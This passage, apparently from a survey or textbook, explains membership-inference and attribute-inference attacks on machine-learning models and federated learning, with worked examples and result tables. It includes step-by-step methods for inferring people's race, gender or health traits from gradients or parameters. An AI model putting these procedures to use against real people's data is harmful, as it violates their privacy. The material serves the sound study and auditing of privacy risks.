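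Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members for CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for CIFAR-100, while a single threshold on the loss found none. For CIFAR-10, giving each record its own threshold raised detection from 0% to 1.7%. Adding the logarithmic scale and the normal distributions raised it to 5.6%, and also querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. A version that takes less compute and never trains its shadow models on the candidates found 7.1%.

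They then repeated the attack using the gradient's length instead of the model's confidence. AUC improved for both LiRA and the single-threshold attack, but neither found more members at low false-positive rates. The length reduces the gradient's millions of numbers to one, which mostly follows the loss because a small error signal makes both small.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on newer models in *ImpMIA*. Ranking CIFAR-10 images by the length of their gradients gave an AUC of 0.61, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01% it found 0.01% of members, no better than chance. They could not test Nasr and colleagues' full attack because its code is not available. Any advantage from the parameters at low false-positive rates probably has to come from the direction of the gradient.

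### Whether the loss is enough

LiRA uses only the target model's output on the candidate. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about training, an attacker with all the parameters could do no better than one with only that output.

The assumption concerns the randomness of training. Two runs on the same data end at different parameters, because programs choose the starting point and the batches at random. Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the final parameters w follow a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics:

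probability of w ∝ exp(−total training loss at w ÷ T)

T, the temperature, is higher when training is more random. Adding a record z to the training data adds only the loss on z to the total. When the attacker compares the two cases, everything else cancels:

likelihood ratio = exp(−target's loss on z ÷ T) ÷ average of exp(−loss on z ÷ T) over models trained without z

The denominator reflects how hard z is for models that never trained on it. It does not depend on the target, so the attacker can estimate it with shadow models. The attacker needs nothing from the target except its loss on z.

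For example, suppose T is 0.2 and models trained without z have a loss on z of 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. The denominator is then 0.21. If the target's loss is 0.2, the ratio is 1.8, so z is somewhat more likely to be a member than before. If the loss is 0.6, the ratio is 0.24.

Suri and colleagues accept the theorem's algebra but argue that its assumption does not hold for ordinary training, and that the theorem discouraged researchers from exploring attacks on parameters. The assumed Boltzmann distribution arises when a training program adds random noise of equal strength in every direction and shrinks its steps towards zero. SGD instead takes a finite number of sizeable steps. Its noise comes from the choice of batches, and near a minimum that noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

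The difference affects where the parameters end up. Picture the loss around them as a valley that is steep in one direction and almost flat in another. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the parameters vary widely along the flat direction and little along the steep one. With SGD, the noise is weak where the valley is flat, and the two effects roughly cancel. For small learning rates and no weight decay (a small pull of every parameter towards zero), the formula that Suri and colleagues use reduces to:

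variance in every direction ≈ learning rate × loss at the bottom ÷ (batch size × (1 − momentum))

Momentum is the share of the previous step that the optimiser carries over into the next one.

A small example shows why this gives the parameters an advantage over the loss. Suppose the curvature is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and a candidate's gradient is 1 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one. Adding the candidate to 1,000 training records moves the minimum of the loss by the gradient divided by both the curvature and 1,000, which is 0.001 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one. Suppose also that the parameters vary by 0.004 in each direction after SGD.

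An attacker with the parameters can measure along the line of the shift, which is 2.5 standard deviations, and finds 28% of such members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker with only the loss finds 0.5% of them at the same rate, because the loss changes by 0.002 against random variation of 0.004, or 0.5 standard deviations. This change is small because the candidate moved the parameters mainly in the flat direction, while its loss responds mainly to movement in the steep one. If the parameters had a Boltzmann distribution, they would vary ten times as much along the flat direction as along the steep one, and the two attackers would do equally well.

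### A score built from influence

With many parameters, the Hessian replaces the two curvatures. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. Multiplying a record's gradient g by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, corresponds to dividing by the curvature in each direction. The result estimates how far, and in which direction, the final parameters would move if the record had more weight in training. Koh and Liang applied this estimate, called an influence function, to neural networks in 2017.

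The score that Suri and colleagues derive mainly measures whether the parameters lie closer to where training would have settled with the candidate or without it. Apart from two small terms for weight decay, it is:

score = loss ÷ (1 + momentum) − (size + alignment) ÷ learning rate

size = |H⁻¹g|² ÷ n

alignment = 2 × (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g)

Here n is the number of training records, and G is the sum of the other records' gradients, divided by n. The size term measures how far the candidate would move the parameters, and the alignment term measures whether the other records would move them in the same direction.

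After training, the gradients of all the training records add up to about zero. If the candidate was one of them, the other records' gradients must cancel its gradient, so G is about −g/n. The alignment is then about −2 times the size, and the two terms add up to minus the size. If the candidate was not a member, the other records' gradients cancel one another, so G is about zero and the terms add up to the size. A more influential record therefore has a wider gap between its member and non-member scores. With the size of 0.1 in the example above, the sum would average −0.1 for a member and 0.1 for a non-member.

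The loss has a plus sign in this formula, although a low loss normally suggests membership. Suri and colleagues show that for typical records the influence terms outweigh the loss term, so the full score still tends to rise as the loss falls.

The experiments fit this account. On a reduced set of shopping records, an attack using size alone identified 0.09% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no better than chance, and one using alignment alone identified 0.7%. Using both identified 16.7%, and adding the loss raised this to 19%. Alignment provides most of the evidence, but the attacker needs the size to judge how strong an alignment to expect from a particular record.

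Suri and colleagues call the method the Inverse Hessian Attack. The table compares it with LiRA on three other tasks.

| Task | Model | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: members found at 0.1% | Inverse Hessian: AUC | Inverse Hessian: members found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records (Purchase-100) | One hidden layer of 32 neurons | 0.644 | 1.0% | 0.703 | 7.5% |
| Odd or even handwritten digits (MNIST-Odd) | Linear model | 0.568 | 0.6% | 0.542 | 0.5% |
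| Classifying clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | One hidden layer of 6 neurons | 0.578 | 0.6% | 0.594 | 0.9% |

The attack's clear win was on shopping records. On the digits, it did slightly worse than LiRA, although the researchers had chosen that task because it was likely to satisfy their theory's assumptions.

The models were also tiny. The largest of the three has about 22,500 parameters, and even its Hessian has some 500 million entries. On a deeper network, the attack at first found 0.16% of members, compared with 9.1% for LiRA. The researchers then increased the damping factor, a constant added to the Hessian to make it invertible, and detection rose to 12.1%. They do not yet know how to choose the factor before an audit, and an attacker who cannot check the results could not tell a good choice from a bad one.

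The attacker must also know every other training record, because the attack relies on a mismatch in G as small as one record's gradient. On the reduced shopping data, detection dropped from 19.1% to 4.2% when the attacker knew only 90% of the other records, and to 1.6% with 80%. An attacker using LiRA detected 2.8% on the same data without knowing any members. Suri and colleagues therefore present the method as a tool for auditors, who have the training data and may not want to set any aside for shadow models. Preparing the attack took 43 minutes, while training LiRA's shadow models took more than three hours.

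This extra knowledge makes it hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the parameters. The researchers therefore gave two output-based attacks the same knowledge of the other records. On the reduced shopping data, their AUCs were 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack. But ordinary LiRA scored 0.767, higher than both output-based attacks, with less information. Extra knowledge should not make a well-designed attack worse, so those two attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. The low agreement between the Inverse Hessian Attack and LiRA is better evidence that the parameters contribute. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, they gave the same answer for only 44% of members, while LiRA and one of the other output-based attacks agreed on 73%.

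The new theory also assumes that the loss is quadratic near its minimum, that training has converged, and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest loss. The last assumption is least plausible for outliers, which are the records most at risk. The theory still refutes the claim that the loss is always enough, but it does not show how much an attacker gains from the parameters of a large network.

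### Self-influence and other tests

Cohen and Giryes proposed a simpler score in 2024, gᵀH⁻¹g, a version of self-influence that accounts for curvature. Their attack labels a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly and its score falls within a range fitted on known examples. Members tend to have scores close to zero.

The formula resembles the squared Mahalanobis distance from the test on a single update, with the Hessian in place of the gradients' covariance matrix. According to the theory that Suri and colleagues use, the two matrices are roughly proportional near a minimum, so the two scores should rank records similarly. The Mahalanobis distance describes how easily an attacker could detect a record if it were a member, but it is much weaker evidence that the record is a member.

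Later tests support this. With an exact Hessian, Suri and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53 for self-influence on their three tasks. Golbari and colleagues, using an approximation, measured an AUC of 0.87 on CIFAR-100, but the score identified only 0.03% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) compared self-influence with three other tests that use a model's internals. The first was the gradient test of Leemann and colleagues, run on 5,000 of each model's gradient entries. The second measured how much an image has to change before the model misclassifies it, and the third was a classifier trained on internal activations. Across four types of network and two sets of photographs, none of them found more than 0.23% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

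Kravchik Taub and colleagues then ran the same gradient test on an artificial image instead of the candidate itself. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until it produced nearly the same activations inside the network as the candidate. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members detected rose from 0.06% to 2.4% for a small vision transformer and from 0.11% to 3.1% for AlexNet, but stayed below 0.4% for DenseNet and ResNet. They chose the settings for each model using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, which an outside attacker would rarely have. Still, a model that looks safe under several tests can leak noticeably under a new one.

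### Rebuilding the parameters from training gradients

*ImpMIA* uses a different relation between the final parameters and the training data. When a training run with weight decay comes to rest, the pull towards zero balances the average gradient of the training records:

weight decay × parameters = −(average gradient of the training records)

The parameters are therefore a weighted sum of gradients from the training records only. A similar result holds without weight decay. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, studied a class of ReLU networks that classify all their training data correctly and train in very small steps. They proved that the parameters approach a combination of gradients from the records closest to the decision boundary, where the network only just prefers the correct class. No one builds this tendency into the training program, so it is an example of implicit bias. Haim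 and colleagues used it in 2022 to reconstruct dozens of training images from small networks.

Golbari and colleagues use it to test for membership. The attacker collects a pool of candidates that contains at least part of the training data and computes the gradient of each candidate's margin, the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest other score. The attacker then looks for the weighted sum of these gradients that best reproduces the model's parameters, and treats candidates with large coefficients as members.

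Suppose a model has the parameters (2, 1, 3), and candidates A, B and C have the gradients (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The only weighted sum of these gradients that gives (2, 1, 3) has weights of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so A and B look like members and C does not. The solution is unique as long as no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many parameters as candidates.

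Real parameters fit the relation only approximately, so the attack solves the problem separately for blocks of about 150,000 parameters and averages the coefficients. A non-member may get a large coefficient in one block by chance, but rarely in many. Members far from the decision boundary have coefficients near zero, so the attack misses them.

The attack needs no shadow models, so Golbari and colleagues compared it with LiRA both when the attacker knew how the target was trained and when they did not. In the second, harder setting, LiRA's shadow models used the wrong learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs. The candidate pool also contained many images from other sources, and the attacker did not know how many candidates were members. The targets were ResNet-18 classifiers. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. CINIC-10 combines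 CIFAR-10 with similar pictures from ImageNet.

| Data | LiRA, training known | ImpMIA, training known | LiRA, training unknown | ImpMIA, training unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 14.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

LiRA was two to four times as effective as ImpMIA when its shadow models matched the target. ImpMIA did better when all the difficulties were present at once. On CINIC-10, LiRA remained ahead at this false-positive rate under any one difficulty alone.

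ImpMIA's own results improved in the harder setting. The method doesn't use the training recipe, so the change in the pool must have helped. The pool had 55,000 non-members instead of 25,000, so at a false-positive rate of 0.01% the attack could wrongly flag five images instead of two. Images from other sources may also be easier to reject as non-members. The AUC of the gradient-length test on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.61 to 0.81 between the two settings, even though the target models were the same.

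ImpMIA also depends on having most of the training data in the pool. When the pool held only 10% of it, the attack found 3.0% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about the same as LiRA. The attack is therefore best suited to people who want to know which part of a public dataset a developer used, or to data owners who want to know whether a developer used their whole collection. It is less useful to an attacker who has only one person's record.

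### Whether good generalisation protects

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, DenseNet and ResNet generalised about equally well but leaked very different amounts of information about their training data. This counts against the argument, made by many researchers, that models leak because they overfit, and that a model that does about as well on new data as on its training data should therefore be fairly safe.

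Carlini and colleagues found the same with LiRA. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of different types and sizes. Among those with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one was 100 times as vulnerable as another. More accurate models also tended to leak more. Their CIFAR-10 models generalised much better than their ImageNet models but were easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

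Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They used a ResNet-18 throughout and varied how it trained on 30,000 CIFAR images. Most variations used augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. The alterations included cropping, mirroring and "cutout", which blanks out a patch. They also attacked copies of a network saved earlier in training, to test the effect of stopping early. The table gives some of the results for LiRA.

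| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Mirroring | 98.8% | 72.6% | 4.5% |
| Cutout and mirroring | 98.9% | 81.4% | 4.6% |
| Cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| All techniques together | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Stopped early | 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.2% |

Combining all the techniques cut detection by a factor of about 100 and raised accuracy on new images by more than 12 points. Stopping training early gave similar protection but lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues then attacked more than 1,000 models with the same architecture and training images, and concluded that how well a model generalises directly affects the attack's success.

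Their results also show that the gap between training and test accuracy is a poor measure of risk. Training with cutout and mirroring left almost the same gap as early stopping, about 17.5 points, yet LiRA found nearly 30 times as many members with cutout and mirroring. Compared with no augmentation, mirroring alone widened the gap but reduced detection by three-quarters.

These findings are compatible with those of Carlini and colleagues, who compared networks of different sizes. Larger networks usually generalise better, but they have more room to fit individual images, so they leak more. Augmentation also improves accuracy, but it makes individual images harder to fit, because the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Carlini and colleagues found that models trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack.

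Augmentation does not always protect training data as well as it did for Rahmani and colleagues. With cropping and mirroring together, their model reached 92.9% accuracy on its training images, and LiRA found 0.33% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues used similar augmentations, mirroring and small shifts, but trained their networks to classify every training image correctly, and LiRA found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate. Golbari and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with cropping and mirroring, and LiRA found 5.3% of members even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A network can probably fit the altered copies too if it trains for long enough, so augmentation would protect well only if training stops before then.

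Accuracy on new data is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the records most at risk. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart LiRA's two distributions were for each one. Images from another collection were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary ones, and images with random labels were much easier.

Feldman's theory of memorisation suggests that careless training may not be the only cause of the problem. If a rare kind of case appears only once in the training data, a network may have to memorise that example to handle similar cases later. A hospital's most accurate model could therefore also reveal the most about its patients with unusual conditions.

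## Inferring attributes and properties from gradients

Every test so far checks whether a known, complete record was in the training data. The operator of a federated learning server often knows whose data each client holds, and may want to learn something else about those people, such as whether a patient smokes or which ethnic group most of a hospital's patients belong to.

An attacker who knows all but one feature of each of the client's records can try every possible value of the missing feature and keep the one whose gradient best fits the client's update. Without any of the client's records, the attacker can instead compute gradients on similar data where the feature is known, and train a classifier to infer the feature from them.

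### Trying each value

Suppose the one-layer network from earlier has all weights and biases at zero, and its gradient is computed on the record (2, 1) of class 1. The attacker knows the class and the first input, but not the second, which is either 0 or 1. They compute the gradient for each possible value and its cosine similarity to the observed gradient.

| Second input | Class 1 weights | Class 1 bias | Class 2 weights | Class 2 bias | Cosine with observed gradient |
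|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | (−1, −0.5) | −0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Only the right value reproduces the observed gradient exactly, so the attacker picks 1.

A client's update usually covers many records, each with its own unknown value. With 50 records and a yes-or-no feature there are 2^50 combinations, about a million billion, so the attacker cannot try them one at a time. Lyu and Chen (2021), in *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, search for all the values at once:

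1. Give each record a set of weights over the possible values, starting from how common each value is in the population.
2. Turn the weights into a blended value. If they favour 1 over 0 by 70 to 30, the value is 0.7.
3. Insert the blended values into the records and compute the gradient they would produce at the parameters the client started from.
4. Take the cosine between this gradient and the one implied by the client's update, and add up the cosines if there are several rounds.
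5. Adjust the weights to raise the total, and repeat.

They tested this on shopping records of which of 600 products each customer bought, hiding one product at a time. For comparison, they trained a model on 1,000 public records to predict the hidden purchase from the other 599, without using any gradients. The table shows the share of customers each method got right.

| Records held by the client | First product: matching | First product: no gradients | Second product: matching | Second product: no gradients |
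|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 82% | 100% | 70% |
| 100 | 100% | 85% | 99% | 76% |
| 500 | 92% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 82% | 76% | 71% |

Matching was perfect for the smallest clients, but for clients with 1,000 records the gradients added only 1 point for one product and 5 for the other. The attacker must find a separate value for every record, but the update contains only their sum.

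The conditions also favoured the attacker. The server isolated the client so that it trained alone, knew every other feature of every record, and knew that all the records were in the training data. The client used all its records in each step, so each epoch was a single step and the update was exactly proportional to a gradient the server could compute. When a client with 100 records trained in batches of 32, accuracy on the second product fell from 99% to 80%. With batches of 8 it fell to 69%, below the accuracy of the model that used no gradients. Isolation mattered less, as matching still got 97% of customers right for the first product and 86% for the second with ten participants and no isolation.

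Wider networks leaked more, as they did in the reconstruction attacks. When a client trained a network with one hidden layer on 300 records of places that people had visited, the attack's accuracy on one type of place rose from 80% to 96% as that layer grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons.

### Training a classifier on gradients

In 2018 Melis and colleagues showed that an attacker can do without the client's records altogether. Their attacker is an ordinary participant in the training, who has some labelled data of their own and wants to know, for example, whether the people in someone else's photographs wear sunglasses. It works as follows:

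1. In each round, save the shared model, work out how it changed since the last round and subtract your own contribution. This leaves the combined update of the other participants.
2. Make batches from your own photographs, some of people with sunglasses and some of people without.
3. Compute the gradient of each batch at the parameters you saved, and label it "sunglasses" or "no sunglasses".
4. After enough rounds, train a classifier on these gradients and apply it to the other participants' updates.

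The best classifier on photographs was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by voting. A gradient has too many entries for a random forest to handle easily, so the attacker splits it into blocks and keeps only the largest entry in each.

Melis and colleagues tested property inference with two participants and 13,233 photographs of faces. While the shared model learned to recognise gender, the attacker distinguished batches of Black people's photographs from other batches with an AUC of 1.0. The gender and race labels had a correlation of −0.005, so race did not help the model with its task. The attacker also detected sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0 while the model learned race, and the AUC was at least 0.91 for all 16 pairs of task and property they report.

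A network can leak race even when its task doesn't require it, because its early layers learn general features. When Melis and colleagues plotted the features in each layer of the gender classifier, photographs clustered by race in the early layers and by gender only in the later layers. A layer's gradient is computed from the error signal and the layer's input features, so features that the task doesn't need still affect the update.

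In another experiment, the shared model learned to classify reviews written by students as positive or negative, and the attacker inferred the writers' gender. The attack reached an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs, while the model was performing well on reviews it had not trained on, so overfitting did not explain the attack's success.

An attacker can also influence training to make the property easier to infer. They add a second output to their own copy of the model, train it to recognise the property alongside the main task, and submit the resulting updates. The shared model then learns to separate data with the property from data without it, so the other participants' gradients on the two kinds of data also become easier to tell apart. Giving the second task more weight raised the attack's AUC.

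The method fails on some properties. In a harder test, where the attacker saw only averages of whole rounds of local training, the method detected two people's faces in another participant's data and missed two others. If the model does not separate a given face internally, the classifier has no signal to detect. The attacker also needs labelled examples, which are easy to get for sunglasses but not for a private individual's face. With several participants, the attacker may learn that someone's data has the property without learning whose.

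### Pooling evidence over rounds

Li and colleagues (2024) tested learned inference from gradients on census records, medical records, voice recordings and two collections of faces. Their attacker is a passive observer with no knowledge of the target records and only 1,000 labelled samples from the same population. Each target batch contained 16 records that all shared the attribute being inferred. The table shows the results when the attribute was not an input to the model and the attacker combined information from several rounds. The correlation is between the attribute and the label the model learned to predict.

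| Data | Model predicts | Attacker infers | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | High income | Gender | −0.20 | 0.992 |
| Health (medical records) | Risk of death | Gender | −0.11 | 0.829 |
| CREMA-D (voice recordings) | Emotion | Speaker's gender | −0.01 | 0.897 |
| CelebA (faces) | Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| UTKFace (faces) | Age group | Ethnicity | −0.18 | 0.917 |

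Leaving the attribute out of the model's inputs barely weakened the attack. With gender included, the AUC was 0.999 on Adult and 0.812 on Health, much the same as without it. The two datasets differed far more at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the attack found 98% of cases on Adult and 16% on Health. Li and colleagues think this is probably because 19% of the Health patients have "unknown" as their gender, a category unrelated to anything else in the record.

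To combine rounds, the attacker trains a fresh classifier for each one, because the parameters have changed and the gradients with them. Each classifier gives a probability for every value a of the attribute. One more classifier for all the rounds together would need an enormous input, so the attacker pools the separate probabilities using Bayes' rule:

log P(a | all R rounds) = sum over rounds of log P(a | gradient in that round) − (R − 1) × log P(a) + constant

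P(a) is the prior, or how common the value is in the population. Each round's probability already includes the prior, so summing over R rounds counts it R times, and the second term removes the extra copies.

Suppose a third of the population are women and everyone in the target batch is the same sex. The classifiers for three rounds give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 that the batch is women. Each is evidence for women because it is higher than the prior of one in three. The prior odds are 0.5 and the odds from each round alone are 1, 1.5 and 1, so the rounds multiply the odds by 2, 3 and 2. The pooled odds are 0.5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 6, a probability of 86%.

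The formula assumes that the gradients from different rounds are independent once the attribute is fixed. They were not independent in these experiments, because every round used the same target batch, and its other characteristics affected the gradient in similar ways each time. The pooled probabilities are therefore probably too close to 0 or 1, although the AUC depends only on how they rank the batches. On most of the datasets, pooling did better than any single round, and single rounds did worse as training went on and the gradients shrank.

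Pooling can also accumulate errors. With only 100 labelled samples from Adult, the attack could still reach an AUC of 0.92, but observing ten rounds was no better than observing five. Gradients late in training vary little, so a classifier needs more samples to learn the differences between them, and the pooled total includes each classifier's mistakes.

Li and colleagues also tried to infer what share of the records in a batch had the property. They sorted batches of 128 records into six brackets, from none to more than 80%, and the AUC ranged from 0.76 on CREMA-D to 0.95 on CelebA. In another test, the attacker had other data from each of five people and had to identify which of them had supplied a batch of eight records. The AUC was 0.89 for faces and 0.68 for voices. The voice model's inputs were chosen to capture emotion and may not have identified speakers well. Of the five defences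 they tried, only DP-SGD remained effective against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Why a larger batch can help the attacker

All four of Li and colleagues' attacks improved as the batch grew, whereas Lyu and Chen's got worse as the client's data grew. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues tried to infer one value shared by every record in the batch, while Lyu and Chen tried to infer a separate value for each record.

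Suppose that, along some direction, the gradients of records with the attribute differ on average from those without it by an amount D, and that individual gradients vary around these averages with standard deviation s. If all n records in a batch share the attribute, averaging leaves D unchanged and shrinks the variation to s/√n. If only one record's value is in question, changing it moves the batch average by only D/n. The separations are:

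shared by the whole batch = (D ÷ s) × √n

one record's own value = (D ÷ s) ÷ √n

With D equal to half of s, this gives:

| Batch size | Shared attribute: separation | AUC | One record's value: separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

An attribute that is barely detectable in one record's gradient can be inferred with near certainty from the average over 64 records, provided they all share it. In the average, the attribute is the signal and everything else about the records is noise. Lyu and Chen's attacker knows the other features of every record and can account for much of this noise, an advantage that the second formula leaves out. But the attacker also has more values to find as the number of records grows.

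Real batches often mix records that have the attribute with records that don't. If a fraction f have it and the attacker compares the batch with one that has none, the separation is f times as large as it would be if every record had the attribute. Melis and colleagues varied this fraction. When the shared model was learning gender from photographs, the attacker could tell whether a particular person appeared in a batch with an AUC above 0.8 for three of the five people tested, even when half the photographs showed someone else. When the model was learning to score reviews, the attacker could identify the author with an AUC above 0.95 even when 70% of the reviews were by others.

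Other participants dilute the signal in the same way. With 12 participants, of whom only one besides the attacker had photographs with the property, the AUC was still about 0.8, and it fell further with more participants. For some review authors it stayed high with 30 participants, probably because those authors used unusual combinations of words. These participant counts are closer to those of a group of hospitals than to the millions of people who train a phone keyboard.

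However, a phone normally holds one person's data, so a server that sees each phone's update separately gets that person's information without other people's mixed in. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel, 2021) tested this with motion-sensor data from phones that people carried in their front pockets. The shared model learned to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs, while the server trained a random forest on the updates to infer each person's gender and whether they were overweight. It got gender right about 90% of the time on one dataset with equal numbers of men and women, but the exact figure is uncertain because the dataset included only 24 people. Accuracy tended to rise as clients trained for more epochs between updates.

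### Regression and the client's own model

Gradient matching works better on some tasks than others. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) trained a network on US census records held by four clients and tried to infer each person's gender. On a classification task, gradient matching was right 71% of the time. On a regression task, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, it did no better than guessing once the client had more than 256 records.

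Regression models are vulnerable to a simpler attack that uses no gradients. The attacker inserts each possible value of the attribute into a record and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on the trained model. This requires knowing the record's public features and true target value, such as the person's income.

For a linear model and a yes-or-no attribute, Diana and colleagues prove that:

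accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E ÷ w²

Here E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records, and w is the weight the model gives to the attribute s, which is 0 or 1. The proof starts from the true target value y, which equals the part predicted from public features, plus w × s, plus an error e. The attacker subtracts the public part from y, divides by w to get s + e/w, and rounds to 0 or 1. The rounding is wrong only if e/w is at least 1/2 in absolute value, which means e² is at least w²/4. The squared errors average E, so at most a share E ÷ (w²/4) = 4E/w² of the records can have an error that large.

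If E is 0.01 and w is 0.5, the attack is right for at least 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 84% of the records. This bound assumes the errors fall where they hurt the attacker most. If the errors were normally distributed with the same E, an error would have to be 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction to mislead the attacker, and more than 99% of the guesses would be right. If w is 0.2, the bound drops to zero. The attack works best on a model that fits the client's records closely and relies heavily on the attribute.

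The shared model is a compromise between clients, so it fits each client's data less well than a model trained on that data alone. Diana and colleagues therefore try to recover the client's own best model first. In linear regression, an eavesdropper can do this from ordinary training messages. Suppose the model has one parameter, and the attacker doesn't know that the client's best value for it is 0.6. The server sends 1.0 and the client returns 0.92, then later the server sends 0.8 and the client returns 0.76. Lowering the starting value by 0.2 halved the client's change from 0.08 to 0.04, so lowering it by another 0.2, to 0.6, would reduce the change to zero. With d parameters, d + 1 exchanges are enough. The recovery is exact if the client uses all its records in every step and approximate if it uses smaller batches.

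No such shortcut exists for neural networks, so a passive attacker uses the last model the client returned. An active server can isolate the client by sending the client's own model back to it each round, as in the earlier membership attacks. Diana and colleagues refine this attack with a faster optimiser, which also makes the interference harder to notice because the client never gets back exactly what it sent. The table shows the share of records for which each attack guessed correctly.

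| Data and attribute | Clients | Gradient matching | Client's last model | After 50 rounds of interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in Louisiana, gender | 10 | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Income in 51 US regions, gender | 51 | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| Medical charges, smoking | 2 | 87% | 96% | 97% |

Interference brought the attack to within a fraction of a point of its score with the client's true best model. Gradient matching scored the same or slightly worse with interference. The percentages for smoking need careful interpretation, because smokers are usually a minority and always guessing "non-smoker" would already be right more than half the time.

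The advantage of attacking the model also depends on how the data is divided among clients. The passive attack on the model did slightly worse than gradient matching when Louisiana's records were divided evenly among the ten clients, but more than 20 points better when the division was most uneven. The uneven division made gender and income more closely related within each client's data, and a model trained mostly on that data learns this relationship. Clients with fewer records were also more exposed because their models overfitted more easily.

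On classification tasks, by contrast, gradient matching seems to do better. Diana and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose a linear classifier predicts high or low income and gives a positive weight to being a man. Changing any record from woman to man raises the predicted chance of a high income, so "man" gives the lower loss for everyone with a high income, and "woman" for everyone with a low one. An attacker who picks the value with the lower loss therefore guesses gender from the income label alone. The neural networks they trained behaved in much the same way.

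### Whether the attacker is only guessing from known patterns

This last case is a small example of the objection raised at the start, that an attack may only apply patterns the attacker could have learned without the model. Jayaraman and Evans's results on race in census records supported that objection for attackers who see only a model's outputs.

They also built an attack that uses the parameters. The attacker knows the sensitive value for some records, such as whether a hospital patient is Hispanic. The attacker changes the value to "Hispanic" in all of these records, runs them through the network and finds the ten neurons that respond most strongly to the patients who really are Hispanic. The activity of these neurons gives a score for each new patient. The table shows what share of the 100 highest-scoring patients were Hispanic, for different numbers of starting records. In the hospital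 data as a whole, 28% were. The attacks on outputs and parameters both include imputation.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack on the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack on the parameters | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker gains a lot from the model when they have little data, but almost nothing when they have plenty. In one test on census data, an attacker with 500 records from sparsely populated areas tried to identify people of Asian descent. Among the 100 people ranked highest by each method, imputation was correct for 46%, and an attack using the model's neurons was correct for 85%.

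The neurons still revealed a pattern in the population. Jayaraman and Evans identified the patients whom imputation would have classed as non-Hispanic but whom the neurons correctly exposed as Hispanic, about 39 per run. When they removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, so leaving the data would have done little for most of them. About 11 other patients became exposed.

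A fair test therefore needs two comparisons. The first compares the attacker's guesses with those of someone who has the same background knowledge but no access to the model or gradient, which shows whether either one helps at all. The second runs the same attack on people whose data wasn't used, which shows whether the attack's success depends on a person's own data.

Lyu and Chen made the first comparison by training a model on public records. It supports their claims for small clients, where matching was right for at least 99% of customers and the public model was wrong for 15% to 30%, but mostly does not at 1,000 records. The number of public records matters here, as it did for Jayaraman and Evans, and an attacker with many more than 1,000 might have come closer to the accuracy of matching.

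Melis et al. and Li et al. assume an attacker who knows no features of the target records and so cannot impute the attribute from them. Both compare their attacks with a guess based on how common the attribute is. But the gradient can reveal the labels in a batch, and the labels may reveal the attribute. Li et al. argue that the leak must be intrinsic to the gradients because most of the attributes correlate only weakly with the label. That argument is weaker when 16 records share the attribute, because their labels together can reveal more about it than a single label would.

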